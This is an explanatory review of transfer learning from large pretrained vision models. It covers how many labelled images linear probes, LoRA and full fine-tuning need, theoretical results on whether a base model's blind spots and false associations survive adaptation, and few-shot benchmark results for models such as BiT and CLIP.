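# Transfer learning from large pretrained vision models: how few new images it needs, and what happens to the base model's blind spots

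## How a pretrained vision model is adapted, and what counts as a blind spot

Transfer learning builds a model in two stages. Engineers first train it on a large, general collection of data, then adapt it to a narrower task with far less data. In computer vision, the first stage produces a *base model*. The images used to train it, with any labels or captions, form the *pretraining corpus*, which ranges from about a million images to several billion. The second stage uses a small labelled dataset, the *new images*, such as a few hundred X-rays or a few dozen photographs of each fish species on a reef. Transfer learning suits fields where images are plentiful but expert labels are scarce. The main questions are how many new images a task needs, and whether training on them corrects the base model's gaps and errors or the adapted model inherits them.

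### From image to answer

Most of a vision model is an *encoder*, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, the image's *features*. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (Rost, Figlia and colleagues, 2026) uses a mid-sized version of DINOv3, a family of models from Meta, to sort underwater photographs into 20 kinds, from octopuses to human divers. The encoder cuts a photo of 384 by 384 pixels into 576 squares and turns each square into 768 numbers. These numbers pass through twelve layers, each of which updates every square's numbers using those of the other squares. An extra list of 768 numbers goes through the same layers, collects information from the whole picture, and becomes the output. The network's 86 million weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, determine every step.

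Training, rather than a person, determines what the 768 numbers represent, and images that the training objective treats as alike end up with similar lists.

A small final layer, the *head*, turns features into an answer. The simplest head is linear. For each possible answer *c*, it takes a weighted sum of the features *z*, using weights *w_c*, and adds an offset *b_c* to get a score, *s_c = w_c · z + b_c*. It then picks the answer with the highest score.

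### Pretraining with labels, with captions, or with neither

The oldest pretraining method uses labels. The network learns to predict the category of each image in the corpus, and the engineers then discard the head and keep the encoder. Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, did this at three sizes: 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, 14.2 million in about 21,000 classes, and some 300 million images with automatically generated labels, about a fifth of them noisy. A label such as "dog" doesn't describe the sofa, the lighting or the room, and the features need to keep only what helps to separate one class from another.

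Captions can describe an image more fully than a class label does. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has two encoders, one for images and one for text, which output lists of numbers of the same length. Each training step compares every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusts both encoders so that true pairs become more similar and all other combinations less similar. SigLIP, introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (2023), keeps the two encoders but treats each image-text combination separately during training, as a match or a non-match (*No Filter*, 2024). The models in *SigLIP 2* (2025) were trained on a larger collection of 10 billion images and 12 billion alt-texts, the short descriptions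 that web pages attach to pictures. The collection covers 109 languages, but the training mix was set so that 90% of the pairs came from English pages.

*Self-supervised* pretraining, the method of the DINO family, uses no labels or captions. The program cuts ten crops from each photo, two large and eight small, and trains the encoder to give matching outputs for all of them. It also hides some squares of the picture and trains the encoder to predict their features from the rest. To build the family's largest training set, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They grouped the images by their DINOv2 features and sampled evenly across the groups, which left 1,689 million. They then added images that resembled those in chosen benchmark datasets, and some whole public datasets.

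Human choices still shape a corpus without labels, and they affect how well the model performs. In a shortened trial by Siméoni and colleagues, a model trained on the raw pool scored 70.1 on iNaturalist 2021, a benchmark of plant and animal photographs, while one trained on their curated mixture scored 87.0. Grouping images by features from the older DINOv2 model also has a drawback, at least in principle, because the sampling cannot balance kinds of image that DINOv2 failed to tell apart. The main DINOv3 network has 6.7 billion weights. The 86-million-weight version in the underwater example was trained to imitate it.

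### Four ways to use a base model on a new task

The underwater collection has 8,171 photos, 6,559 for training and 1,612 for testing. Its classes are unbalanced, as they tend to be in field collections. The training set has 2,200 photos of fish and 20 of octopuses.

A *linear probe* freezes the encoder and trains only a linear head. Rost and colleagues ran each photo through DINOv3 once, stored the 768 numbers it produced, and fitted a logistic regression, which picks the head's weights to make the correct labels as probable as possible. With 20 kinds, the head has 20 × 768 weights and 20 offsets, or 15,380 adjustable numbers. An ordinary laptop computed these 768 numbers for every photo in the collection in about 17 minutes, and a fit took seconds. Because the encoder is frozen, a photo of an octopus produces the same 768 numbers after adaptation as before, and only the way the head weighs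 them changes.

*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, changes the features a little. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, devised it for language models, and it works on any network made of large weight matrices. For a pretrained matrix *W₀* with *d* rows and *k* columns, the method keeps *W₀* fixed and trains a correction that is the product of two thin matrices:

*W = W₀ + BA*, where *B* is *d × r*, *A* is *r × k*, and the rank *r* is far smaller than *d* or *k*.

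*B* starts at zero, so training begins exactly at the base model. For a 768-by-768 matrix with 589,824 entries, *B* and *A* at rank 4 have 6,144 entries in total. In *How many labels do you need?*, Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi (2026) used rank 4 on two matrices in every layer of a DINOv2 encoder. This gave them about 149,000 trainable weights, or 0.17% of the model. At rank 4, each correction can act along only four independent directions. As *r* grows towards the matrix's full size, LoRA approaches full fine-tuning.

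*Full fine-tuning* updates every weight in the encoder along with the head, starting from the base model's values. Those values keep their influence because the training is short and the steps are small. For tasks with fewer than 20,000 labelled images, Kolesnikov and colleagues ran just 500 update steps. With 86 million adjustable weights, a model can overfit a few hundred photos by relying on their incidental details. A common precaution, which Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi took with their fully fine-tuned networks, is to give earlier layers smaller updates than later ones. Many papers call any of these procedures "fine-tuning", so a finding about inherited faults means little unless the reader knows which layers were updated.

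*Zero-shot* use needs no training and no new images, but requires a base model with a text encoder, such as CLIP or SigLIP. The user puts each class name into a sentence, such as "A photo of a turtle". The text encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, the image encoder does the same for the photo, and the predicted class is the one whose sentence is most similar to the photo. Radford and colleagues note that this amounts to a linear head whose weights come from text instead of labelled examples. The wording matters, since a class name like "crane" may mean a bird or a machine. Using the sentence template instead of the class name alone raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, the standard 1,000-class benchmark, by 1.3 points, and averaging over 80 templates added another 3.5. Zero-shot use also fails where class names are rare in captions. Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi got a *balanced accuracy*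 (the share of correct answers in each class, averaged over classes) of 0.58 on the 20 underwater kinds, where guessing gives 0.05, but 0.15 on a set of coral and seabed classes.

### How studies measure the result

The number of *shots* is the number of new labelled images per class, so five shots on the underwater task means 100 photos. A *learning curve* plots performance against the number of new images. It usually rises steeply and then flattens, and its shape is more informative than any single point.

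*Accuracy* is the share of test images the model classifies correctly. It can hide failures on rare classes. Only 10 of the 1,612 underwater test photos show octopuses, so missing them all would lower accuracy by only 0.6 points. *Macro F1* gives rare classes the same weight as common ones by averaging the F1 scores of all classes. The F1 score for octopus is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), where precision *P* is the share of photos labeled octopus that do show one, and recall *R* is the share of octopus photos that the model labels correctly. Missing every octopus would lower macro F1 by about five points.

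*ROC-AUC* suits yes-or-no tasks such as detecting a disease. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. It measures only ranking, so a model with a high ROC-AUC can still give many wrong answers at the cut-off a clinic uses. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy on the subgroup of images the model handles worst. *Effective robustness* is measured on test images that differ from the training images. It is the model's accuracy on those images minus the accuracy expected of models trained from scratch that do equally well on ordinary images.

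### Blind spots and where they come from

A model with a good average can still fail on one recognisable kind of picture. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, define this formally. Take a classifier *f*, a set of labelled images *D*, and a performance measure *p*. A *blind spot* is a subset Ψ of *D* that a single human-understandable idea unites and on which the classifier does significantly worse than on the rest:

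*p(f, Ψ) ≪ p(f, D \ Ψ)*.

Both conditions matter. Misclassified images with nothing in common don't form a blind spot. A search that collects only the failures from a group of similar images will overstate the problem. Plumb and colleagues note that if a model is right on 90% of photos of zebras with people, a method that returns only the misclassified 10% gives the impression that the model always fails on such photos.

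The definition of a blind spot requires a classifier, because an encoder alone gives no answers and so has no error rate. A base model's blind spots therefore show up only through a head or a set of text prompts, and part of any measured failure may come from the head or the wording of the prompts.

Blind spots have three sources. The first is *missing coverage*, where relevant images were rare or absent in the pretraining corpus. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (2019) tested six recognition systems on household items photographed around the world. All six did substantially better on items from high-income homes, apparently because things like dish soap look very different from country to country. Pretraining on many images of plastic squeeze bottles does little to help an encoder recognize a bar of soap in a dish.

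A *false association* is a link in the training data between a label and a cue that does not define it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022) observe in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* that models can struggle to recognise skis with nobody on them, because people usually appear in photos of skis. A *counterexample* is an image in which the association fails, such as a photo of skis leaning against a wall. New images can also bring false associations. Some dermatologists mark suspicious lesions with a surgical pen, and Plumb and colleagues cite skin-cancer models that learned to rely on the ink.

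*Lost detail* is information in the picture that the features do not preserve. In pretraining, Kolesnikov and colleagues randomly flipped images left to right and kept the label, a routine way to add variety to the training data. This rewards an encoder for treating an object and its mirror image alike, which is a problem if the task is to sort left gloves from right ones. When adapting the model, they left out the flips for tasks in which the label depends on orientation, but the encoder had already learned from millions of flipped pictures. Whether a loss counts as a fault depends on the task. Saleh and Rahimi Azghadi credit DINOv2's success across reefs partly to features that suppress water colour, but the same property would be a handicap for grading water quality.

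Problems can come from a base model's design as well as its training data. *What DINO Saw* (Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the features of a square from an image can be used to predict its position in that image. With DINOv2, they could, even on microscope images that have no natural top or bottom, with an *R²* (the share of variation the prediction explains) of 0.8 or more. The paper also found a positional bias in DINOv3, and much less in CLIP and in models pretrained with labels. If a materials scientist labels a few patches in one corner of an image, the head trained on them can associate a material with that corner. The head learns this false association during adaptation, but the positional information comes from the base model's features.

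How a blind spot can be fixed depends on its cause. A linear probe can learn to discount a misleading cue if the new images include counterexamples and the features also encode the true cue. But it cannot recover detail missing from the features, no matter how many new images it is trained on, because those features are its only input. Only methods that change the encoder might recover that detail.

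### Why the two questions belong together

The fewer the new images, the more of the adapted model's behaviour comes from the base model. Salman and colleagues show why with a linear classifier that starts from weights learned on a large dataset. Write *x* for a new image's list of numbers, *y* for its label (0 or 1), *w* for the weights and σ for the function that turns a score into a probability. The gradient, which sets the direction of each training step, is

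*(σ(w · x) − y) x*.

This is a multiple of *x*. Every step therefore adds a multiple of a new image to the weights, and the total change is a weighted sum of the new images. With 768 weights and 100 new images, the weights do not change along at least 668 independent directions. If a false association lies along one of them, adaptation does not change it.

The argument holds exactly for that classifier but is only suggestive for a deep network, where a change in one layer alters the inputs of the next. It also does not apply to a linear probe, whose head is usually trained from scratch. A linear probe inherits all of the encoder's blind spots, whether it is trained on ten images or ten thousand, because the encoder is frozen.

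Experiments on whole networks point the same way. For *The Role of Pre-training Data in Transfer Learning*, Entezari, Wortsman and colleagues (2023) trained more than 4,000 networks, varying the pretraining corpus and the number of new images across nine tasks, mostly with full fine-tuning. The choice of corpus noticeably affected accuracy with a few images per class, but the difference largely vanished with all the available images. Average accuracy across the tasks then ranged from 79.5% with the least helpful corpus to 82.4% with the most helpful, against 65.7% for training from scratch. However, two models with the same average accuracy can fail on quite different images, and Entezari and colleagues did not test whether the blind spots of the different corpora faded along with the gap in accuracy.

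## What theory predicts about the number of images and about inherited errors

Mathematical models of adaptation are simple enough for a researcher to follow every weight from pretraining to the end of adaptation. They can therefore show whether a base model's blind spots fade as new images accumulate, which average accuracy can't. Most are linear models or two-layer networks, so they predict patterns rather than how many photos a marine biologist has to label.

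### Why a head needs few examples

A linear rule on *d* input numbers has *d* unknown weights, and each labelled example gives one equation. With noisy labels, the error of the best-fitting rule shrinks in proportion to *d/n*, where *n* is the number of examples. An underwater photo of 384 by 384 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, has 442,368 numbers. DINOv3 turns them into *k* = 768 features, and the error of a linear head on those features shrinks in proportion to *k/n*. The head therefore needs 576 times fewer examples than a linear rule on the pixels to reach the same error, provided that a weighted sum of the features can give the right answer.

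Someone also has to train the encoder. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, work out the combined cost. They assume *T* pretraining tasks with *n₁* examples each and a new task with *n₂* examples. In every task the label is a weighted sum of the same *k* features plus noise, and only the weights differ between tasks. If the encoder is linear, the error on the new task is at most of the order of

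*dk/(n₁T) + k/n₂*,

against *d/n₂* for learning the new task alone. The term *dk* is the number of weights in the encoder. All *n₁T* pretraining examples help to estimate them, so a large corpus makes that part of the error tiny and leaves *k/n₂*.

The guarantee holds only if pretraining covers the new task. The pretraining images must vary in every direction in which the new images vary, and the bound grows as 1/*c*, where *c* is the smallest ratio of the old variance to the new. If the pretraining images have a hundredth of the variance of the new ones in some respect, such as the murkiness of the water, the bound is at least a hundred times larger. The pretraining tasks must also be diverse enough to use all *k* features between them, because training cannot learn a feature that no label depends on.

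*On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (2020) extends the argument beyond linear models. The number of examples needed to pretrain on *t* diverse tasks grows as *C(H) + t·C(F)*, where *C(H)* is the complexity of the set of possible encoders and *C(F)* is the complexity of the set of possible heads. Once the encoder is accurate, the number of examples needed for a new task grows only with *C(F)*.

The rate *k/n₂* can overstate the difficulty of training a head with many weights, such as 768 per class, on five photos of each class. Du and colleagues also analyse encoders with many features, where they limit the size of the heads' weights instead of their number. The new examples then contribute an error of the order of *R√λ/√n₂*, where *R* measures the size of the heads and *λ* is the variance of the inputs along their most variable direction. This expression does not include the number of features,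 so having many features adds little error if a head with small weights is good enough.

### Why larger base models can need fewer new images

Many guarantees for transfer learning have the form

*error ≤ m^(−a) + n^(−b)*,

where *m* is the number of pretraining examples, *n* is the number of new ones, and *a* and *b* are positive constants. Fukuchi, Hataya and Matsui (2026), in *Provable Target Sample Complexity Improvements as Pre-Trained Models Scale*, point out that this form cannot explain a common experimental finding, that base models with more pretraining need fewer new images. Take *b* = 1/2. An error of 0.05 then requires at least 400 new images, since 400^(−1/2) = 0.05. More pretraining shrinks *m^(−a)* towards zero, but the floor of 400 stays where it is, whether *m* is a million or ten billion. The exponent *b* determines how fast new images reduce the error, and it does not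 depend on *m*.

Their alternative is *caulking*, named after the filling of gaps. Engineers cut the pretrained network into a feature extractor *g_e* and a final part *g_h*, freeze both, and train a small *adapter* *g_a* between them:

*f(x) = g_h(g_a(g_e(x)))*.

Suppose a base model can recognise beds in photographs and the new task is to recognise them in clip art. If the features of clip art differ from those of photographs only by a rotation and a shift, the adapter just has to learn these, which takes far fewer examples than learning what a bed looks like.

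Fukuchi and colleagues describe the simplicity of the set of possible adapters with a number *β*, which is larger for simpler sets. Another number *α*, at most 1, describes how smooth *g_h* is. If some adapter in the set fills the gap almost exactly, the error is at most of the order of

*n^(−2αβ/(2αβ + 1))*,

up to logarithmic factors. If additional pretraining leaves a simpler gap to fill, *β* rises with *m*, and the exponent on *n* improves with it. For example, with *α* = 1, raising *β* from 0.5 to 2 raises the exponent from 1/2 to 4/5. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 then takes about 316 new images instead of 10,000.

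The theorem shows that simpler gaps reduce the number of new images needed, but not that any particular pretraining method produces simpler gaps. Fukuchi and colleagues leave that as an open question. In one experiment, they adapted two networks, with 26 million and 68 million weights, to clip art. The larger network did better with a one-layer adapter, while the smaller one needed a deeper adapter. This fits the theory, but the experiment compared network sizes, not amounts of pretraining data. The theorem also covers only an adapter in a single place, so it does not yet apply to LoRA, which corrects many layers.

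The saving also depends on the smoothness of the function the new task requires. Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Transfer Learning*, study a pretrained model placed between two learned maps. One map makes new inputs resemble the pretraining inputs, and the other turns the model's outputs into answers for the new task. With *n* new inputs of *d* ≥ 3 dimensions, the error falls as *n^(−(q+1)/(2q+d))*, where *q* measures the smoothness of the data distribution. When training from scratch, it falls as *n^(−p/(2p+d))*, where *p* measures the smoothness of the function to be learned. If *d* = 10 and *p* = *q* = 1, these rates are *n^(−1/6)* and *n^(−1/12)*, so 100 new images with the base model give the same error as 10,000 without it, again ignoring constants. But if the function is much smoother, with *p* = 3, the error falls faster when training from scratch. Cao and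 colleagues also cite proofs that transfer may not help when the learner lacks information about how the two tasks are related.

### What overlap between the tasks is worth

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks*, calculate the value of that relationship exactly for a simple case. They study networks with infinitely many neurons per layer, a limit in which averages over neurons become predictable although the features still change during training. In their linear version, the inputs have *D* numbers and the pretraining task depends on a single direction in the input space. Pretraining on unlimited data multiplies the variance of the features along that direction by 1 + *χ* and leaves the other directions alone. They then freeze the encoder and fit a head on *n = νD* new examples, where *ν* is less than 1. If *ρ* is the cosine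 of the angle between the directions of the two tasks, the share of the new task's variation that the model fails to explain is

*(1 − ν) · (1 − ρ²(1 − 1/(1 + χν)²))*.

Without pretraining it is 1 − *ν*.

With 1,000 input numbers, 100 new examples and *χ* = 10, a model without pretraining leaves 90% of the variation unexplained. Pretraining reduces this to 22.5% if the new task has the same direction as the pretraining task, and a model trained from scratch would need 775 examples to match that. At *ρ* = 0.5, pretraining reduces it only to 73%, equivalent to about 269 examples from scratch. If the directions are perpendicular, pretraining does not help.

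With limited pretraining data, the features also amplify directions that are only noise, which can make the adapted model do worse than one without pretraining. Experiments with small colour photographs broadly agree with the theory. Lauditi and colleagues pretrained a two-layer network on 10,000 images of two classes, then adapted it with 200 images of two other classes. The adapted network beat one trained from scratch. In runs with frozen features, the benefit of stronger feature learning during pretraining shrank as the number of new images grew.

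A real base model may have some of the features that a new task needs, lack others, and rely on some that are irrelevant. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, count the cost of each group. In a diagonal linear network, every weight of a linear rule is the product of two trainable numbers, and training both numbers favours rules that use few inputs. Suppose there are *d* candidate features, of which *s* matter. Let *r* be the number of relevant features that the base model misses or uses with the wrong sign, and *f* the number of irrelevant ones it uses. If the labels have no noise, full fine-tuning finds the right rule from a number of examples of the order of

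*s + f + r·log d*.

The factor log *d* comes from having to find a feature among all the candidates, so it applies only to features that are missing or have the wrong sign. With 10,000 candidates and 50 relevant features, a model that starts with none of the relevant ones needs about 510 examples, leaving out constants. A model that starts with 45 of them needs about 96. If it also uses 100 irrelevant features, it needs about 196.

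Noisy labels change what happens to the irrelevant features. Training then has to stop early, before the model fits the noise. Declèves and colleagues prove that a model stopped at the right time has found all the relevant features and added no new irrelevant ones. But it may keep the irrelevant features it inherited, and in general more examples do not remove them. Their bound for this case has extra terms, *r² + rf*, which they suspect come from the method of proof.

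This happens because of the training method. In this network, fitting the new data by gradient steps approximately minimises a penalty. For a feature outside the base model's set, the penalty is the size of its weight. For an inherited feature, it is twice that if the sign flips and zero if the sign stays the same, whether or not the feature is relevant. In this model, more data alone won't remove false inherited features, but a different training objective can. The *weighted lasso*, a statistical method that also puts a small penalty on inherited features, removes them.

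### Which weights the new images can change

The simplest case, a model with one layer of weights, shows where inherited errors come from. Adapting a linear classifier only adds multiples of the new images to its weights, as its gradient showed earlier. The same is true of a linear model trained on squared error, whose gradient is also the error times the input, *(w · x − y) x*. The weights therefore never change in any direction perpendicular to the *span* of the new images, which is the set of all their weighted sums.

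Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, turn this observation into a theorem about where training ends. Their Theorem 4.1 concerns logistic regression on new images that span only part of the input space. With a suitable step size, gradient descent from the base model's weights *w_base* converges to

*w_final = w_data + P w_base*.

Here *w_data* lies in the span of the new images and depends only on those images and their labels. *P w_base* is the part of the base model's weights perpendicular to that span.

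To prove this, we can add to the weights a vector perpendicular to every new image. The predictions on those images don't change, so the errors and the gradient don't either. Training from *w_base* therefore takes the same steps as training from the part of *w_base* inside the span of the new images, and the perpendicular part stays unchanged. Within the span, the loss has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting point.

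The theorem assumes that such a lowest point exists. Logistic regression has none if a linear rule separates the two classes perfectly, which is usually the case with fewer images than weights. The part of the weights inside the span then keeps growing slowly, but the perpendicular part stays fixed, because that half of the proof applies after every step and does not need a lowest point. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights slightly at each step, breaks the result because the perpendicular part then shrinks towards zero.

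A model with two weights shows what this means for blind spots. Its input *x* has two numbers, the irregularity of a skin lesion's outline and the strength of some other cue, and its output is a risk score. The base model's weights are (1, 2). The only new image is *x* = (1, 0), with a target score of 3. The base model predicts 1, so the error is −2, and every training step moves the weights along (1, 0). Training ends at (3, 2), with the second weight unchanged because the new image has none of the second cue.

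Whether it helps to keep the second weight at 2 depends on facts that the new image does not contain. If the second cue is the lesion's colour and the true weights are (3, 2), the unchanged 2 is useful knowledge that the model could not have learned from the new image. If the cue is instead ink from a surgical pen and the true weights are (3, 0), the 2 is an inherited error, and the model outputs 5 instead of 3 for a lesion with *x* = (1, 1).

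A counterexample is a lesion with the same outline and some ink, *x* = (1, 1), again with a target of 3. With this one image added, the weights have to satisfy *w₁* = 3 and *w₁ + w₂* = 3, so training ends at (3, 0), which removes the false association.

To correct the weights, the new images have to include lesions both with and without ink. If the only new image is *x* = (1, 1) with target 3, training changes nothing, because the base model already predicts 1 + 2 = 3 and the error is zero. The model still gives a lesion with the same outline and no ink a score of 1 instead of 3.

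The theorem also limits how far a better base model can help. On test images inside the span of the new ones, the final predictions depend on *w_data* alone, so every base model gives the same predictions, including any errors caused by false associations in the new images. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish an *in-support shift*, which only changes the mix of familiar kinds of image, from an *out-of-support shift*, which brings in kinds that the new images lack. They conclude that pretraining can help with an out-of-support shift but not with an in-support one, and their tests on fine-tuned image networks mostly support this. Outside the span, the predictions depend on the base model's weights, for better or worse. Salman and colleagues planted a bias in image networks using a pattern absent from the new images, and the bias survived adaptation.

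### How full fine-tuning distorts good features

With an encoder and a head, the base model's behaviour outside the span is no longer safe from change. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, analyse the smallest model with both parts, *f(x) = v · (Bx)*. The matrix *B* is the encoder and *v* is the head, so a linear probe trains *v* alone and full fine-tuning trains both. For the squared error, the gradient with respect to *B* is

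*2 Σᵢ eᵢ v xᵢᵀ*,

where *eᵢ* is the prediction error on new image *xᵢ*.

Multiplying this matrix by an input *u* that is perpendicular to every new image gives zero, so the features *Bu* of such an unfamiliar input stay the same while the features of familiar inputs change. The head also changes to match the changed features, so it no longer matches the unchanged features of unfamiliar inputs. Kumar and colleagues call this mismatch *feature distortion*.

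The effect shows up with one feature and two input numbers. Let the true weights be (3, 3) and the base model's encoder be *B* = (1, 1). This encoder is perfect because a head of 3 gives the right answer for every input. The only new image is again (1, 0) with target 3.

A linear probe solves *v* · 1 = 3 and gets *v* = 3, so the combined weights are (3, 3). The probe is correct on every kind of input, even though it was trained on only one.

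For full fine-tuning, the head *v* starts at 0 and the encoder starts at (1, 1). Training changes the encoder's first entry, *b*, but not its second, because the new image is 0 in that position. The head changes at a rate proportional to *b*, and *b* changes at a rate proportional to the head. With very small steps, this keeps *v² − b²* constant at −1. Training stops when *vb* = 3, which gives *b* ≈ 1.88 and *v* ≈ 1.59. The combined weights are then (3, 1.59), so the model fits the new image exactly but outputs 1.59 instead of 3 for the unfamiliar input (0, 1).

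If engineers train the head first, they start full fine-tuning from *v* = 3. The error on the new image is already zero, so the weights stay at (3, 3).

Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for new images that span only part of the input space and test inputs that extend beyond that part. During full fine-tuning from a random or zero head, the error on those test inputs never falls below a certain minimum, so stopping early does not avoid it. The minimum rises with the distance between the starting head and the ideal one, and falls as the error in the base model's features grows. As the features approach perfection, the linear probe's error on unfamiliar inputs becomes negligible next to that of full fine-tuning. On familiar inputs, full fine-tuning has the lower error if the features are imperfect, because it can adjust them and a linear probe cannot.

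The proof that training the head first helps is narrower, because it covers only perfect features, for which a linear probe alone would be enough. For imperfect features, Kumar and colleagues have no proof that the two-step method keeps the error low. They support it with experiments, in which it did best on average on both familiar and unfamiliar images.

The theory of distortion assumes that the base model is right about unfamiliar inputs. If the encoder in the example still starts at (1, 1) but the true weights are (3, 0), the second input is a false cue. A linear probe ends at (3, 3), and so does full fine-tuning after training the head first. Full fine-tuning from a zero head ends at (3, 1.59), which is closer to the true weights. The distortion that would damage a good feature here cuts the weight on the false cue by nearly half, even though no training example contradicts the cue.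 Training the head first preserves whatever the base model has learned, including its false associations.

How much of pretraining survives fine-tuning also depends on the size of the starting weights. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) studies diagonal linear networks in which the encoder's weights come from pretraining and the head restarts at a chosen size. Among all the rules that fit the new data, training finds one that minimises a penalty, and the penalty is lower for features that were strong in pretraining. The size of the new head enters the penalty equally for every feature, so a large head makes the differences between features negligible, and pretraining no longer influences which rule training finds.

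A small head lets the network reuse its pretrained features, but Anguita and colleagues find a trade-off between reusing features and learning better ones. The network can do some of both if its earlier layers had smaller weights than its later ones at the start of pretraining. In deep image networks, the same settings affected how well the fine-tuned model did on new images. Two models trained on the same corpus and the same new images could therefore inherit different amounts from pretraining.

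### What the theory leaves out

None of these results gives the number of images needed for a real task, because the bounds omit constant factors, and quantities such as *β* or the number of missing features are unknown before adaptation. Several results also assume that input values vary independently, whereas real cues occur together, as ink and suspicious lesions do. Independence makes false features easier to correct because it supplies counterexamples, in which the false cue appears without the true one. Even under this assumption, Declèves and colleagues find that false features can survive.

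Deep networks are a larger gap in the theory, because the span argument does not hold exactly for them. Adaptation can change a deep network's answer for an image that is perpendicular to all the new ones, and the linear theory does not determine whether the new answer is better. The argument would still apply if adaptation moved the weights so little that the network's output changed almost linearly with them, but the relevant directions would then be in the space of weights instead of pixels. Kumar and colleagues suggest extending their analysis to that case, but have not done so. There is no comparable general theorem for adaptation that changes the features substantially.

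Most of these guarantees assume that the pretrained model has not lost detail the new task needs. Du and colleagues assume that a weighted sum of shared features gives the right answer, and Fukuchi and colleagues assume that some adapter can recover it.

The encoder (1, 1) from earlier is an example of what happens otherwise. It adds the outline and the ink into one feature, so the images (1, 0) and (1, 1) have features 1 and 2. Both have a target of 3, and no head can predict 3 for both. The best compromise is *v* = 1.8, which gives predictions of 1.8 and 3.6. Adding a thousand more copies of the counterexample would not make a linear probe right about both images.

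Lauditi and colleagues find the same floor when pretraining is so intense that the features collapse to a single direction. With plentiful pretraining data, a head on those frozen features leaves a share 1 − *ρ²* of the new task's variation unexplained (75% at *ρ* = 0.5), however many new images there are. Full fine-tuning can recover the lost detail because the pixels still contain it, but the model has to learn it from the new images. In the model of Declèves and colleagues, learning each such feature takes about log *d* examples in addition to the one needed to fit its weight.

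## Benchmark tests: accuracy from one to a few hundred images per class

In a benchmark test, researchers take a public dataset, keep a few labelled images ("shots") of each class, adapt a base model to them, and measure its accuracy on the dataset's standard test images. Since 2019, ten images per class have been enough for good accuracy on everyday objects and animals. Results vary far more for other kinds of image. The developers of some methods also used more labelled images than the stated number of shots.

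### Replacing labels with a larger corpus

For their largest BiT model, Kolesnikov and colleagues pretrained a network of 928 million weights on 300 million images, then fine-tuned all its weights on small random samples of standard datasets. On ImageNet, it reached 72.0% accuracy with five images per class, 76.8% with ten, 84.1% with 100, and 87.5% with all 1.28 million training images. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photos in ten classes such as cats and trucks, it reached 97.0% with ten images per class and 99.4% with all the training images.

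The first 10,000 ImageNet photos brought the model to 76.8% accuracy, the next 90,000 added 7.3 points, and the last 1.18 million added 3.4. The shortfall from the full-data accuracy was 15.5 points at five images per class, 10.7 at ten and 3.4 at 100. Going from five images to ten divided the shortfall by 1.4, and going from ten to 100 divided it by 3.1, which is close to the 1/√*n* rate that appears in several of the bounds. Three points can't establish a rate, but they suggest that, for tasks like this one, halving the shortfall takes roughly four times as many images.

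Some of the remaining error comes from the labels. People who checked the mistakes of the model trained on all of ImageNet clearly preferred the official label to the model's answer in only 19% of cases. On CIFAR-10, about half of the mistakes came from ambiguous pictures or wrong labels.

A larger pretraining corpus helped only when the network was large enough. The smallest BiT network sometimes did worse after pretraining on 300 million images than on 14 million. The largest network, pretrained on 300 million general images and then given a new head and a few images per ImageNet class, beat networks that had already trained on every labelled image in ImageNet. Kolesnikov and colleagues also tested 19 tasks with 1,000 labelled images each, including satellite photos, medical scans and counting objects. Average accuracy rose from 66.9% after pretraining on 1.28 million images to 70.6% with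 14 million and 76.3% with 300 million.

Beal, Wu and colleagues (2021) measured how many labels a larger pretraining corpus saves at Pinterest, the image-sharing site. In *Billion-Scale Pretraining with Vision Transformers for Multi-Task Visual Representations*, they tagged pictures by style, with categories such as "screenshot" and "mosaic". They had 72,000 labelled images, with an average of 6,200 labels per category. A network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on all 72,000 chose a correct top tag 94.7% of the time. The same network pretrained on 1.3 billion images reached 94.6% with 500 images per category, about a twelfth as many. With five images per category, the larger corpus raised accuracy by 20 percentage points.

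Pinterest also used training data beyond the 500 images per category. It trains one encoder for many tasks at once, and it kept all the labelled images for the other tasks. The billion-image corpus also came from Pinterest itself, which probably explains part of the reduction in labels. In a test of finding a matching product, the same network scored 39.6% after pretraining on ImageNet, 46.7% after 940 million Instagram images, and 52.4% after the Pinterest corpus. A team whose images look nothing like a large public corpus shouldn't expect a twelvefold reduction in labels.

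### What a class name is worth in labelled images

Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot CLIP with linear probes trained on CLIP's features using up to 16 labelled images per class. Averaged over 20 datasets, zero-shot CLIP did as well as a probe trained on four images per class.

The number of images per class that a probe needed to match zero-shot CLIP varied widely between datasets, with a median of 5.4 and a mean of 20.8. It was 16 on ImageNet and an estimated 184 on another dataset. On two datasets, one of flower species and one of satellite photos, a probe trained on a single image per class already did better than zero-shot CLIP, which used only the class names. Zero-shot CLIP was also weak at detecting tumours in lymph node tissue, counting objects and recognising German traffic signs, tasks where ordinary captions seldom state the answer.

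One example can be worse than none because, as Radford and colleagues explain, a single image usually contains several visual concepts, and a learner can't be sure which one the label refers to. A class name identifies the concept directly, but a photo labelled "turtle" may also show a diver, some coral and blue water. A probe trained on that photo can therefore learn to associate the label with the diver.

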